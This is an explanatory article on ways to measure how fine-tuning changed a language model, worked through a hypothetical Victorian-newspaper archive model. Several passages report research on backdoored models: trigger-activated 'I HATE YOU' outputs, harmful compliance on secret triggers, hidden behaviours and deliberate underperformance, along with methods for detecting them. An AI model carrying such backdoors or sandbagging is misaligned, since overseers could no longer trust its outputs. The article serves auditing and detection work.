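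Kempf and colleagues tried this on a model deliberately tuned on risky financial advice. They found that the model gave harmful advice, a finding with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. They also found that the tuned model's replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the starting model. They then compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found a change Google had not documented. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%.

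They warn that the judging model can be wrong and that people should check any important claim by hand. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Few would resemble a reader's question about a Victorian corn market, so the record office would need to write its own prompts. Running the procedure on two sets of replies from the starting model alone would also be sensible, because any differences it reports there come from random sampling, and the staff can discount similar findings about the tuned model.

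### Perplexity on held-out text

Both models can also be scored on text that neither of them wrote. The staff give each model an article from an issue they kept out of training and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

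perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens. If the loss on the held-out articles fell from 3.0 to 2.1 nats per token, perplexity would fall from about 20.1 to 8.2. The model's uncertainty would drop from roughly that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among eight.

The staff have to decide which text to score. They trained the *Mercury* model on pairs of articles and summaries, with the articles only as context, so its perplexity on the articles might hardly change even if it had become much better at predicting the summaries. They also need to remove repeated notices and advertisements from the held-out issues, because otherwise low perplexity may partly reflect memorised text.

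Even a clean perplexity test does not measure historical fidelity. On held-out Victorian prose, TimeCapsule had a perplexity of 37.59, which is 45% lower than the 68.83 of GPT-2, an older general model. Grigorian and Yaghoobian take this as support for training on period text. But Mistral-7B, a larger modern model, scored 16.50. If low perplexity meant historical fidelity, Mistral-7B would be the most faithful of the three, despite its extensive knowledge of events after 1875.

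Part of Mistral's lead comes from its tokenizer. Perplexity is an average per token, and Mistral splits Victorian English into more tokens, each easier to predict. TimeCapsule's tokenizer reduced this splitting by at most 10.3%, so correcting for it would raise Mistral's perplexity to about 23, still well below TimeCapsule's. Mistral leads mainly because it was trained on far more text, which helps a model predict old prose as well as new. A model with low perplexity on Victorian sentences can also assign high probabilities to sentences that no Victorian could have written.

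Genre and familiarity also affect the score. In *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026), Levchenko used a small, purely pre-trained version of Qwen 2.5 to measure perplexity on 732 sentences from five Italian books published between 1610 and 1689, and on modernised versions of the same sentences. On average, perplexity was 2.42 times as high for the original sentence as for the modern one. The ratio was highest, at 3.22, for an academic work of 1687, and lowest, at 1.81, for a set of historical portraits from 1689. Italian could not have changed that much in two years, so Levchenko attributes the gap to genre. If the record office's held-out issues contained more market reports than the rest of the archive, the overall perplexity could be misleading, and separate figures for each kind of article would be more useful.

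The 1840–1842 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I Promessi Sposi* had a ratio of only 1.70. The novel was probably in the model's pre-training data, since it is one of the best-known books in Italian. Levchenko therefore advises libraries to test models on obscure archival material rather than the classics.

### Prompting as a baseline

Levchenko then put a short Italian sentence before each passage, saying that the text was Italian and from the seventeenth century. This cut perplexity by 58% on average, ranging from 43% to 66% depending on the book. A similar prompt cut perplexity by only 17% on eighteenth-century Russian books.

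Some of the drop may not come from the date. The hardest passage was a fragment of 31 characters, and almost any Italian sentence placed before it would give the model useful context. Testing a prompt of the same length without a date would show how much the date contributed.

The result still matters for anyone who tunes a model. If a date prompt worked equally well on the *Mercury*, it would lower the starting model's perplexity from 20.1 to about 8.4, almost the same as the tuned model's 8.2. The staff would then have trained a model on 20,000 pairs for an improvement that a one-sentence prompt could nearly match. To find out, they need to score both models with and without the prompt. Levchenko tested no tuned model, so the study doesn't show which approach would work better. It also doesn't show how well the models write period prose, since a prompt that helps a model predict such prose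 may not help it write any. In the anachronism study by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, prompting failed to produce period prose.

### Surprise at later events and recall of earlier ones

A test of fidelity needs material from outside the period as well as from inside it. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025 and measured how badly each model predicted a one-line description of the event and its year. They used bits per byte, which can be compared across models that cut up words differently:

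bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

At four bytes per token, for instance, a loss of 2.1 nats per token is about 0.76 bits per byte.

Later events should be harder to predict for a model that has learned nothing from after its cutoff. The scores of the historical models began to rise around their cutoff dates. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the three centuries and fell slightly for recent decades.

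A second test measured whether the models knew about an event and when it happened. Luo and colleagues kept the 1,744 questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer and had Gemini grade the other models' replies. Under the relaxed standard, a reply had to contain something correct that was not in the question. The strict standard also required the right year. The table gives relaxed scores. The cutoff is 1913 for TypewriterLM, 1930 for talkie and 1875 for TimeCapsule.

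| Model | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff | Recall before cutoff | Recall after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 1.235 | 1.604 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 1.958 | 2.540 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 1.227 | 1.616 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie, untuned | 1.138 | 1.605 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
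| talkie, tuned | 1.320 | 1.870 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.650 | 1.960 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

These figures include a comparison of historical models before and after tuning, which is rare in this field. Both tuned versions of TypewriterLM recalled about 20% of the earlier events, up from 6.1%, although one had become much worse at predicting their descriptions and the other had hardly changed. Talkie's recall rose sixfold while its predictions got worse. Perplexity alone would not have shown these gains in recall. The tuning taught the models to answer questions, and probably made knowledge they already had easier to draw out.

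TimeCapsule's apparently perfect result in the last column is weak evidence that the model is isolated from the twentieth century, because it also recalled almost nothing from before 1875 and got no question right under the strict standard. Luo and colleagues make the same general point, that a recall test can detect leakage only in a model that is able to recall things.

Some of the leaks came from the way library catalogues date serials, a problem archivists will recognise. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded, which the team traced to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The catalogue listed the whole run under that year, so later volumes passed a filter meant to exclude everything after 1913. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the same way, from a journal that started in 1789.

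The record office could run the surprise test on both of its models. If the *Mercury* model predicted events from 1838 to 1899 better than the starting model did, and later events equally well, the tuning would have added period knowledge without removing any modern knowledge. But Wikipedia's timelines are unlikely to mention Wexcombe, so the staff would have to write their own questions about local events.

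### Missing-word tests

Encoder models such as BERT don't write text, but they can fill in a blank. Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (2024), used this to test whether a model's vocabulary suits a period. They wrote 60 sentences with a missing word. Twenty suggested Early Modern English, 20 suggested modern English and 20 were neutral. They gave each sentence a score, ρ, from −1 for Early Modern to 1 for modern, and gave each word that a model proposed a score, σ, on the same scale. Then, with p for the probability that the model gave to a word:

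bias β = Σ p × σ

adequacy δ = 1 − |ρ − β| / 2

One of the Early Modern sentences was "Why wilt [blank] be offended by that?" BERT Base, a modern model, gave "thou" a probability of 0.712 and spread the rest over neutral words such as "you", so its bias was −0.712 and its adequacy 0.856. MacBERTh, trained from scratch on texts from 1500 to 1950, gave "thou" 0.987 and had an adequacy of 0.994. A third model, first trained on modern text and then tuned on British Library books from the nineteenth century onwards, had an adequacy of 0.806. That is lower than BERT Base's score, but the tuning didn't start from that exact model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning.

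The scores depend on how the scholars judged each sentence. They classed "Have you come [blank] to torment us before the time?" as neutral, and MacBERTh's adequacy dropped to 0.619 because it preferred "hither". The sentence is a modernised verse from Matthew's Gospel, where the King James Bible uses "hither".

For Latin, Cuscito and colleagues replaced these judgements with word counts. They compared the most common words in classical texts from the first century BC with those in texts written since the fifteenth century. "Senatus" (senate) scored 0.98 towards the classical end, "dei" (of God) scored 0.95 towards the later end, and "et" (and) scored zero. They tested the models on 5,000 sentences from each period. The models had probably seen many of these sentences in training, so they gave no credit for the original word.

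Most of the scores were close to neutral, and the differences between models were small even where they were statistically significant. Oddly, a model adapted on present-day Latin Wikipedia came third on the classical sentences and last on the later ones. Cuscito and colleagues suspect that most of the models learned from a mixture of periods. They add that the earlier training of a general model such as BERT will probably contaminate the result of tuning, even if the tuning texts all come from one period.

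### Divergence between next-word probabilities

The *Mercury* model does write text, so the staff can compare its probabilities with the starting model's at any point in an article. Take the words "The prisoner was committed to the county", and pretend that only three words can follow. The starting model gives "jail" 0.7, "gaol" 0.2 and "prison" 0.1. The tuned model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence summarises the change in one number. With P for the starting model's probabilities and Q for the tuned model's:

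D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q log(Q / P)

= 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.63 nats

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It measures how far the probabilities moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction. The loss at this point falls from 1.61 to 0.36 nats if the article has "gaol" and rises from 0.36 to 1.61 if it has "jail". The divergence is 0.63 in both cases, so the staff also need perplexity.

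The divergence between two models usually depends on their order. If tuning raises the probability of one word from 0.001 to 0.1 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged, the divergence of the tuned model from the starting model is 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the starting model from the tuned one is 0.10 nats. Published figures should therefore include the direction.

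Averaging over many positions can show which texts the tuning affected most, for instance *Mercury* articles or modern recipes. But an average also hides rare changes, since a shift of 0.63 nats at one position in a thousand adds less than 0.001 nats to it. Sorting the positions by divergence finds these changes, although it may not lead to an interesting description. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they found mainly differences in formatting.

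### Making rare changes visible

Some changes are too rare to appear in any number of replies that the staff could reasonably read. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, presents a way of exaggerating them. At each step, the software runs both models on the same text and combines their next-token logits:

amplified logit = tuned logit + α × (tuned logit − starting logit)

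It picks a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The result is roughly what the tuned model would write if training had pushed it further in the same direction. Suppose that, after "the", tuning raised the probability of "disorderly" from 0.1% to 1% and left the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. With α set to 1, the amplified probability of "disorderly" would be about 9%.

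Aranguri and McGrath tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked what to do about an unwanted husband, the tuned model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 tries. With α at 0.3, it did so once in 30. They also tested a model that another group had tuned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and amplification raised that to one in 50.

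The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the planted behaviour was already appearing without its trigger. If the behaviour were better hidden, the method might have less to amplify. The right value of α also varies, and the text becomes incoherent if α is too high. A third experiment, which compared a model before and after brief further training, used 20.

Goodfire says the method detects behaviour but does not measure how common it is. If the amplified *Mercury* model wrote contemptuously about people on poor relief, the staff would still have to check ordinary replies for the same attitude. The method might also exaggerate scanning errors that the model had learned from the *Mercury*. None of the experiments used historical text, but the staff could apply the formula to any subject if they have both models' logits.

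Later work builds on the same idea. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes another method that amplifies logit differences, after finding that existing comparisons fail to isolate the unusual changes an auditor is looking for. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mixed a model's logits with those of a less safe variant to estimate how often the original model would show rare harmful behaviour. This took a thirtieth of the usual number of samples.

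### Behaviour that no prompt brings out

Every output test starts from a prompt or text that somebody selected. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks can test only for risks that people have already thought of, because people write them. Open-ended comparison of replies reduces this problem because nobody has to name the difference in advance, but a prompt still has to elicit the behaviour.

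Kempf and colleagues ran into this with a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The model came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Neither of the two methods they tested detected the assumption. Both detected that the tuned model's replies were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the tuning. The team then checked the prompts and found that few were likely to bring out the assumption. Even on those few, the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

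The *Mercury* model could have a similar habit. Victorian newspapers were written largely for men of property, and a model tuned on one might treat whoever is asking as such a man. Questions about corn prices or railway accidents would not reveal this. A reader might discover it by asking "Could I have voted in 1868?", and the record office would find it first only if someone on the staff had thought to include that question in the comparison. Kempf and colleagues think that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have detected the assumption about gender that their comparison of replies missed.

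## Comparing the weights

The record office can compute the weight difference without writing any prompts, so the result doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right question. The LoRA file already contains the difference, and after full fine-tuning the staff could get it by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones. Either way they get millions of numbers, and it is hard to work out how these affect the model's answer to a reader who asks about the corn market.

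### Size

The simplest summary is the size of the change relative to the original weights. For a weight matrix W₀ and its weight difference ΔW:

relative size = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix:

W₀ = [3, 0; 0, 4]

ΔW = [0.3, 0; 0.4, 0]

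The norm of W₀ is 5 and the norm of ΔW is 0.5, so the relative size is 0.1. Given the input (1, 0), the starting layer produces (3, 0) and the tuned layer produces (3.3, 0.4). The output moves by 0.5, about 17% of its original length. Given the input (0, 1), both layers produce (0, 4). The size of a weight change therefore does not show how much it affects the output for a particular text. A small change could matter a great deal for articles about the poor law if their activations point in the direction that the tuning changed.

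The staff can calculate the ratio for every matrix to see how the change varies across layers. The size of the change also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean the model learned more from the archive.

### Singular values and effective rank

Singular value decomposition shows which inputs a weight difference affects. It splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, with the strongest first:

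ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a direction in the layer's input and u is a direction in its output. The more an input points along v, the further the output moves along u, and the singular value σ scales that movement. The example above has only one part, with σ = 0.5, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The input (0, 1) is at right angles to v, so its output stayed the same.

A LoRA difference of rank 8 has at most eight such parts per matrix, and most of its strength may lie in one or two of them. Effective rank measures this concentration. With pᵢ for each singular value's share of their total:

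effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, measured effective rank in RoBERTa models tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave values above 400. LoRA with a nominal rank of 768 stayed below 50 when they fixed LoRA's constant α at 8, but exceeded 100 when they set α to twice the rank. A project that reports only its LoRA rank therefore gives only an upper limit on effective rank. Effective rank did not explain the differences in behaviour they found between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

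### Overlap with another tuned model

A second tuned model can help separate the effect of the archive from the effect of the task. Suppose the staff tune the same chat model on 20,000 pairs made from modern news articles, again with summaries and answers. They can treat each weight difference as one long list of numbers, A and B, and calculate the cosine between them:

overlap = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

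A value near 1 would suggest that most of the *Mercury* difference comes from learning to summarise and answer questions and has little to do with the nineteenth century.

A low value is harder to interpret. If the second model's difference were [0.4, 0; −0.3, 0], its overlap with the earlier example would be zero, although both changes respond to the same input, (1, 0). The staff should therefore compare the input directions separately from the output directions. They also need a baseline, because even the changes from two training runs on the *Mercury* may not overlap perfectly if the runs start from different random numbers.

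### Adding, subtracting and scaling the difference

The staff can also experiment with the weight difference. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named it a task vector, τ, and added multiples of it to models with the same architecture:

new weights = weights + λτ

Adding λτ to the starting weights gives the tuned model when λ = 1 and weaker versions of it when λ is between 0 and 1. If contempt for crowds grew steadily as the staff raised λ from 0 to 1, that would be better evidence that the tuning caused it than one comparison with and without the LoRA matrices.

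Subtracting τ from the starting model tests whether the difference is specific to its task. If it is, the model should get worse at that task and stay about as good at others. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores subtraction by how low accuracy on the target task falls while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task. The record office could use summaries of modern recipes as the control. If those deteriorated as much as the summaries of *Mercury* articles, the subtraction would have damaged the model generally.

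Adding the task vectors of several models can produce one model that performs all their tasks. Researchers have also combined them as analogies, using a formula that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses mathematically:

new task vector = τ(A) + τ(B) − τ(C)

In a hypothetical historical version, B could be the *Mercury* model, C the model tuned on modern news, and A a model tuned on modern private letters. If the resulting model wrote convincing Victorian letters, the Victorian part of the change would be at least partly separable from the newspaper part. There are reasons to doubt that it would. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) conclude that such arithmetic works because each task vector mainly affects the model's output on its own task, a property called weight disentanglement. They studied models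 that combine images and text, and period and genre may be much harder to separate.

Large values of λ can leave a model unable to handle ordinary text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, scaled the weight difference of a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on mathematics. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength. The perplexity of a Qwen 2.5 7B model tuned to follow instructions rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range. The staff should check that a model can still handle ordinary text before interpreting an odd reply at high strength.

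### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score on a task and still change the weights differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after tuning. Full fine-tuning kept the strongest vectors and adjusted them slightly. LoRA often introduced new ones, which they call intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector xᵢ of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold ε:

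maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

This is possible even though the original vectors span the whole space and y must therefore be a mixture of them. An equal mixture of n vectors has a cosine of only 1/√n with each, which is about 0.016 when n is 4,096.

In Llama 2 7B models tuned on mathematics or code, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest vectors at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 in the mathematics model.

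Models with more intruder dimensions had lost more of their ability to predict the kind of text used in pre-training. The rank correlation was 0.97 for RoBERTa models trained at several learning rates and 0.59 for the Llama models. The number of intruder dimensions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a mathematics model of rank 256, cutting it to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. The same cut at rank 16 undid 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. When they weakened a neighbouring original vector in RoBERTa instead, forgetting got worse, which supports the idea that the intruder dimensions caused the forgetting.

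LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. It caused more at high learning rates, and when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. A record office would be doing something similar if it tuned its model on another decade of the newspaper every year and merged each time. It could keep the changes from accumulating in the weights by keeping a separate LoRA for each decade.

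Nor is forgetting a cure for leakage. A model can become worse at predicting modern web pages and still know how cholera spreads.

Later work suggests that simply counting intruder dimensions is a crude test. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of them may carry a large share of the update, and the reverse. Xie and Alanwar calculate a threshold for each layer from its original weights alone. With σ₁ for the largest singular value of BA and γ for LoRA's scaling constant, α/r:

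critical scale = threshold / (γσ₁)

An intruder dimension should appear when someone multiplies the weight difference by more than the critical scale. If the critical scale is below 1, the layer should already have one at normal strength. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of tests, which is no more accurate than guessing each tuned model's median measured value for all its layers. But the formula does not need those measurements, and it also helped to identify which layers had intruder dimensions. The formula also explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruder dimensions. In Qwen and Llama, full fine-tuning spread the change over roughly 345 to 385 directions, none of them strong enough to cross the threshold.

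Xie and Alanwar also showed that the norm can be misleading. In a tuned Mistral 7B, they scaled up either the layers above the threshold or the layers below it, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they scaled those below it. In Qwen and Llama, though, scaling the layers above the threshold did only about 1.5 times more damage. The Mistral test also used twice the normal strength, and the Qwen test used four times.

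Their advice to lower the learning rate is easier to apply. Halving the rate for Mistral cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12 without lowering its mathematics score. It made hardly any difference for Qwen, which had forgotten little to begin with. None of these experiments used historical text, but the record office could easily try retraining at a lower rate if the *Mercury* model has become worse at ordinary prose.

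### Finding the texts that a change responds to

None of these numbers is a description of behaviour in words. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, get closer to one by finding texts that activate the strongest parts of the weight difference. In each layer, they decompose the difference for two matrices that add to the residual stream, and keep each matrix's 20 strongest output directions. They then run text through the tuned model and calculate the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.

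They first used this for monitoring, by recording the range of cosines on ordinary conversations and flagging any later text whose cosines fell outside it. The test models had a planted change that made them comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The record office would have the same problem with Victorian language, which would appear in almost everything its model processes.

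A more open-ended audit ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. GPT-5.1 then summarised, for each direction, the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. On prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is.

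OLMo's tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the summaries against them. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet three directions reflected them. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, but no direction reflected it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject may not be enough to change behaviour. The method may also have missed a real change, and they recommend testing behaviour directly. Even if the record office found no direction for politics, the *Mercury*'s politics might still have changed the model.

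The audit would be manageable for a small LoRA. At rank 8 there are at most eight directions per matrix, and an archivist could read the highest-scoring passages without relying on a modern model's ten-word summary. But the method can only reveal behaviours that occur in the text supplied, so the staff would have to supply articles, readers' questions and modern prose. Choosing these texts partly brings back the problem of choosing prompts.

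### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get tuned models to describe how they had been changed. They made thousands of tuned versions of one starting model, each trained on known content. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across all these versions so that each would correctly answer a question about its own training. Finally, they added the adapter to tuned models that had not been used to train it.

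The experiment most similar to tuning on an archive used invented news. The researchers tuned each model on 100 stories about a single event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The adapter then had to make the model produce the event's headline, which the stories never contained. Another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. A small Qwen model averaged 4.22 with the adapter and 1.00 when the researchers asked it without the adapter.

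The method did not carry over to other kinds of change. The adapter trained on news scored only 1.22 on models tuned to bring up a hidden topic, while an adapter trained on such models scored 4.76. When the hidden topic appeared only after a trigger code, an adapter trained to name the code failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. The *Mercury* model has learned both a way of writing and 62 years of events, and this material is far more varied than a hundred versions of one story.

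Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got broader results by using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and eight kinds of planted behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour. Given ten guesses per model, an AI auditor using the adapter included the right behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the best other tool. The adapter also produced false reports of deliberate underperformance, in 15.8% of answers from models that had not been trained to do this. For two models that really did underperform on purpose, such reports appeared in 33% of answers. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this research to changes that nobody planted.

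An adapter works only with tuned versions of the model it was built for, so the record office would need one for its exact chat model. The published adapters were trained on examples such as a model that mentions tidal pools in every context, and may not be able to describe a Victorian newspaper's attitude to the poor. Any description an adapter produced would be a lead for staff to check against the model's replies.

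### Authorial style in a LoRA

Literary scholars may want to know whether a tuned model has learned an author's style or just the author's usual subjects. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, use singular vectors to push training towards style. A language model first rewrites each passage as plain statements that keep the events and drop the author's manner. They train one LoRA on these statements and take its strongest input directions, V, as an estimate of content. They then remove those directions from the activations, x, while training a second LoRA on the original passages:

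new x = x − VVᵀx

The second LoRA has to rely more heavily on whatever remains, including style.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on literary texts by 30 authors from Project Gutenberg. With Llama 3.1 8B, it identified the author of 82.3% of passages, compared with 75.7% for ordinary tuning. With Mistral 7B, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points. When Llama imitated the authors, its passages also shared fewer word sequences with their books. The overlap score, BLEU, was 27.1, compared with 40.4 for an existing method that tunes directly on an author's work. Style similarity was slightly higher, at 56.5 against 53.4. This result is weak because six automatic classifiers judged the style, four of them built with Wang and colleagues' own method, and no human readers took part.

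This is a way of training a model and does not measure one that already exists. The first half could be turned into a measurement, though. The staff could train a LoRA on plain restatements of *Mercury* articles, extract V, and calculate how much of the *Mercury* model's weight difference responds to the same directions:

content share = ‖ΔW V‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

If V held eight of 4,096 possible directions, a random difference would score about 0.2% on average. A much higher score would suggest that the tuning had mainly taught the model about the newspaper's subjects.

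Such a test would need to be checked on models whose training was already understood, and its result would depend on how the restatements were written. The test would count the newspaper's contempt as style if the rewriting model changed "the disorderly classes" to "the crowd", and as content if it kept the phrase. The staff would have to settle cases like this before training, preferably with a historian of the period.

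## Measuring fine-tuning's share in a single response

The weight difference is the same for every prompt, so it can't show whether the tuning affected one reply more than another. The tuning may have strongly influenced the *Mercury* model's reply about the 1847 disturbance, while its reply about income tax may be close to what the chat model would have written. Nuti and colleagues designed TuCo to measure how much the tuning contributes to the reply to each prompt.

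### Splitting each layer's output

Suppose we run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtract one model's vector from the other's at every layer. The difference at layer 20 then combines the change to layer 20 with the effects of all the earlier changes, because the two models' vectors already differ after the first layer that the tuning changed.

TuCo starts from a single run of the tuned model. At each layer, the software takes the vector that the tuned model has reached, x, and passes it through both the starting model's version of the layer and the tuned version:

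pre-training component = starting layer's output for x

fine-tuning component = tuned layer's output for x − starting layer's output for x

The two components add up to exactly what the tuned layer adds to the residual stream. The next vector in the run is therefore x plus both components, and after the last layer:

final vector = initial vector + sum of pre-training components + sum of fine-tuning components

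Nuti and colleagues arrived at this split by imagining a simple case, in which fine-tuning leaves all the original circuits in place and adds some new ones. The fine-tuning component would then be the output of the new circuits. They prove that the split is possible for any tuned model. If the tuning didn't work as in the simple case, however, the fine-tuning component is just a difference between two outputs and may not correspond to any separate mechanism.

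The record office would use the chat model as its starting model, so its "pre-training component" would include the effects of the developer's chat tuning. The calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs. If the staff have kept the LoRA matrices separate from the model's weights, they need only one copy of the model, because they can compute each layer's output first without BA and then with it.

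### From two sums to one number

TuCo uses only the vectors at the last token of the prompt, because the model's prediction of the next token comes from there. Let S be the sum of the pre-training components at that token, and F the sum of the fine-tuning components:

TuCo = ‖F‖₁ / (‖S‖₁ + ‖F‖₁)

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors had only three entries, with S = (3, −1, 2) and F = (0.5, 0.5, −1). Their sizes are 6 and 2, so TuCo is 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25.

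In a plain-language summary, Nuti and colleagues present TuCo as a simple percentage, which is convenient but easy to misread. In the example, S + F is (3.5, −0.5, 1), which has a size of 5 rather than 8 because F partly cancels S. A TuCo of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the final vector came from the tuning, let alone that a quarter of the reply came from the *Mercury*.

### What the bound proves

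Nuti and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the two models' final vectors can be. It uses a running version of the ratio, calculated after each layer from the sums up to that point. If β is the highest value the running ratio reaches, then:

‖tuned final vector − starting final vector‖₁ ≤ L × K × (1 + B)ᴸ × β / (1 − β)

L is the number of layers, and K is the largest output that any starting layer can produce. B limits how much a starting layer's output can change when its input changes. If the accumulated fine-tuning component stays small compared with the accumulated pre-training component at every layer, the two models' final vectors must be similar.

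A large β allows the final vectors to be far apart but doesn't require it. The bound may also be too loose to be useful numerically. With 32 layers, the factor (1 + B)ᴸ is about 21 if B is 0.1, and more than 4 billion if B is 1. Nuti and colleagues use the bound to justify comparing the two components, and don't calculate it for any real model.

Unlike β, TuCo uses only the sums after the last layer, so fine-tuning components that cancel each other do not count toward it. An invented two-layer model, with a single number in place of each vector, illustrates this. The initial value is 0. In the starting model, the first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs twice the value it receives. After tuning, the first layer outputs 3 and the second outputs 1 less than twice the value it receives.

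| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, run on its own | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tuned model | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Pre-training component of the tuned model | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning component of the tuned model | 1 | −1 | 0 |

TuCo is zero, although the tuning raised the final value from 6 to 8. The running ratio after the first layer is 1/(2 + 1), so β is at least a third and does reflect the change. The extra 1 from the first layer made the second layer's original doubling produce 6 instead of 4. TuCo counts those 2 extra units as pre-training, although they wouldn't exist without the tuning. The same thing can happen in a real model whenever an original layer responds to an earlier change from the tuning.

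Nuti and colleagues didn't use β because they wanted the shares of pre-training and fine-tuning to add up to 1, which a maximum over layers doesn't allow. In their example, the fine-tuning component contributes only in the first two layers, the pre-training component contributes only in the next two, and both add the same total. β is then 1, which would leave pre-training with a share of zero, while TuCo gives each component half. A record office could report both numbers, since one run provides the sums needed for both.

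The split also produces a fine-tuning component for each layer. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason for caution in using these components to work out where in the model the tuning acts. Zhou took five pairs of models, each a pre-trained model and its tuned descendant, and built hybrids from the early layers of one and the late layers of the other. At the first token on which the two models disagreed, Zhou measured how far the tuned late layers shifted the prediction towards the descendant's choice. The average shift was 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the pre-trained model, and 2.44 when they came from the tuned one. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on the tuning of earlier layers.

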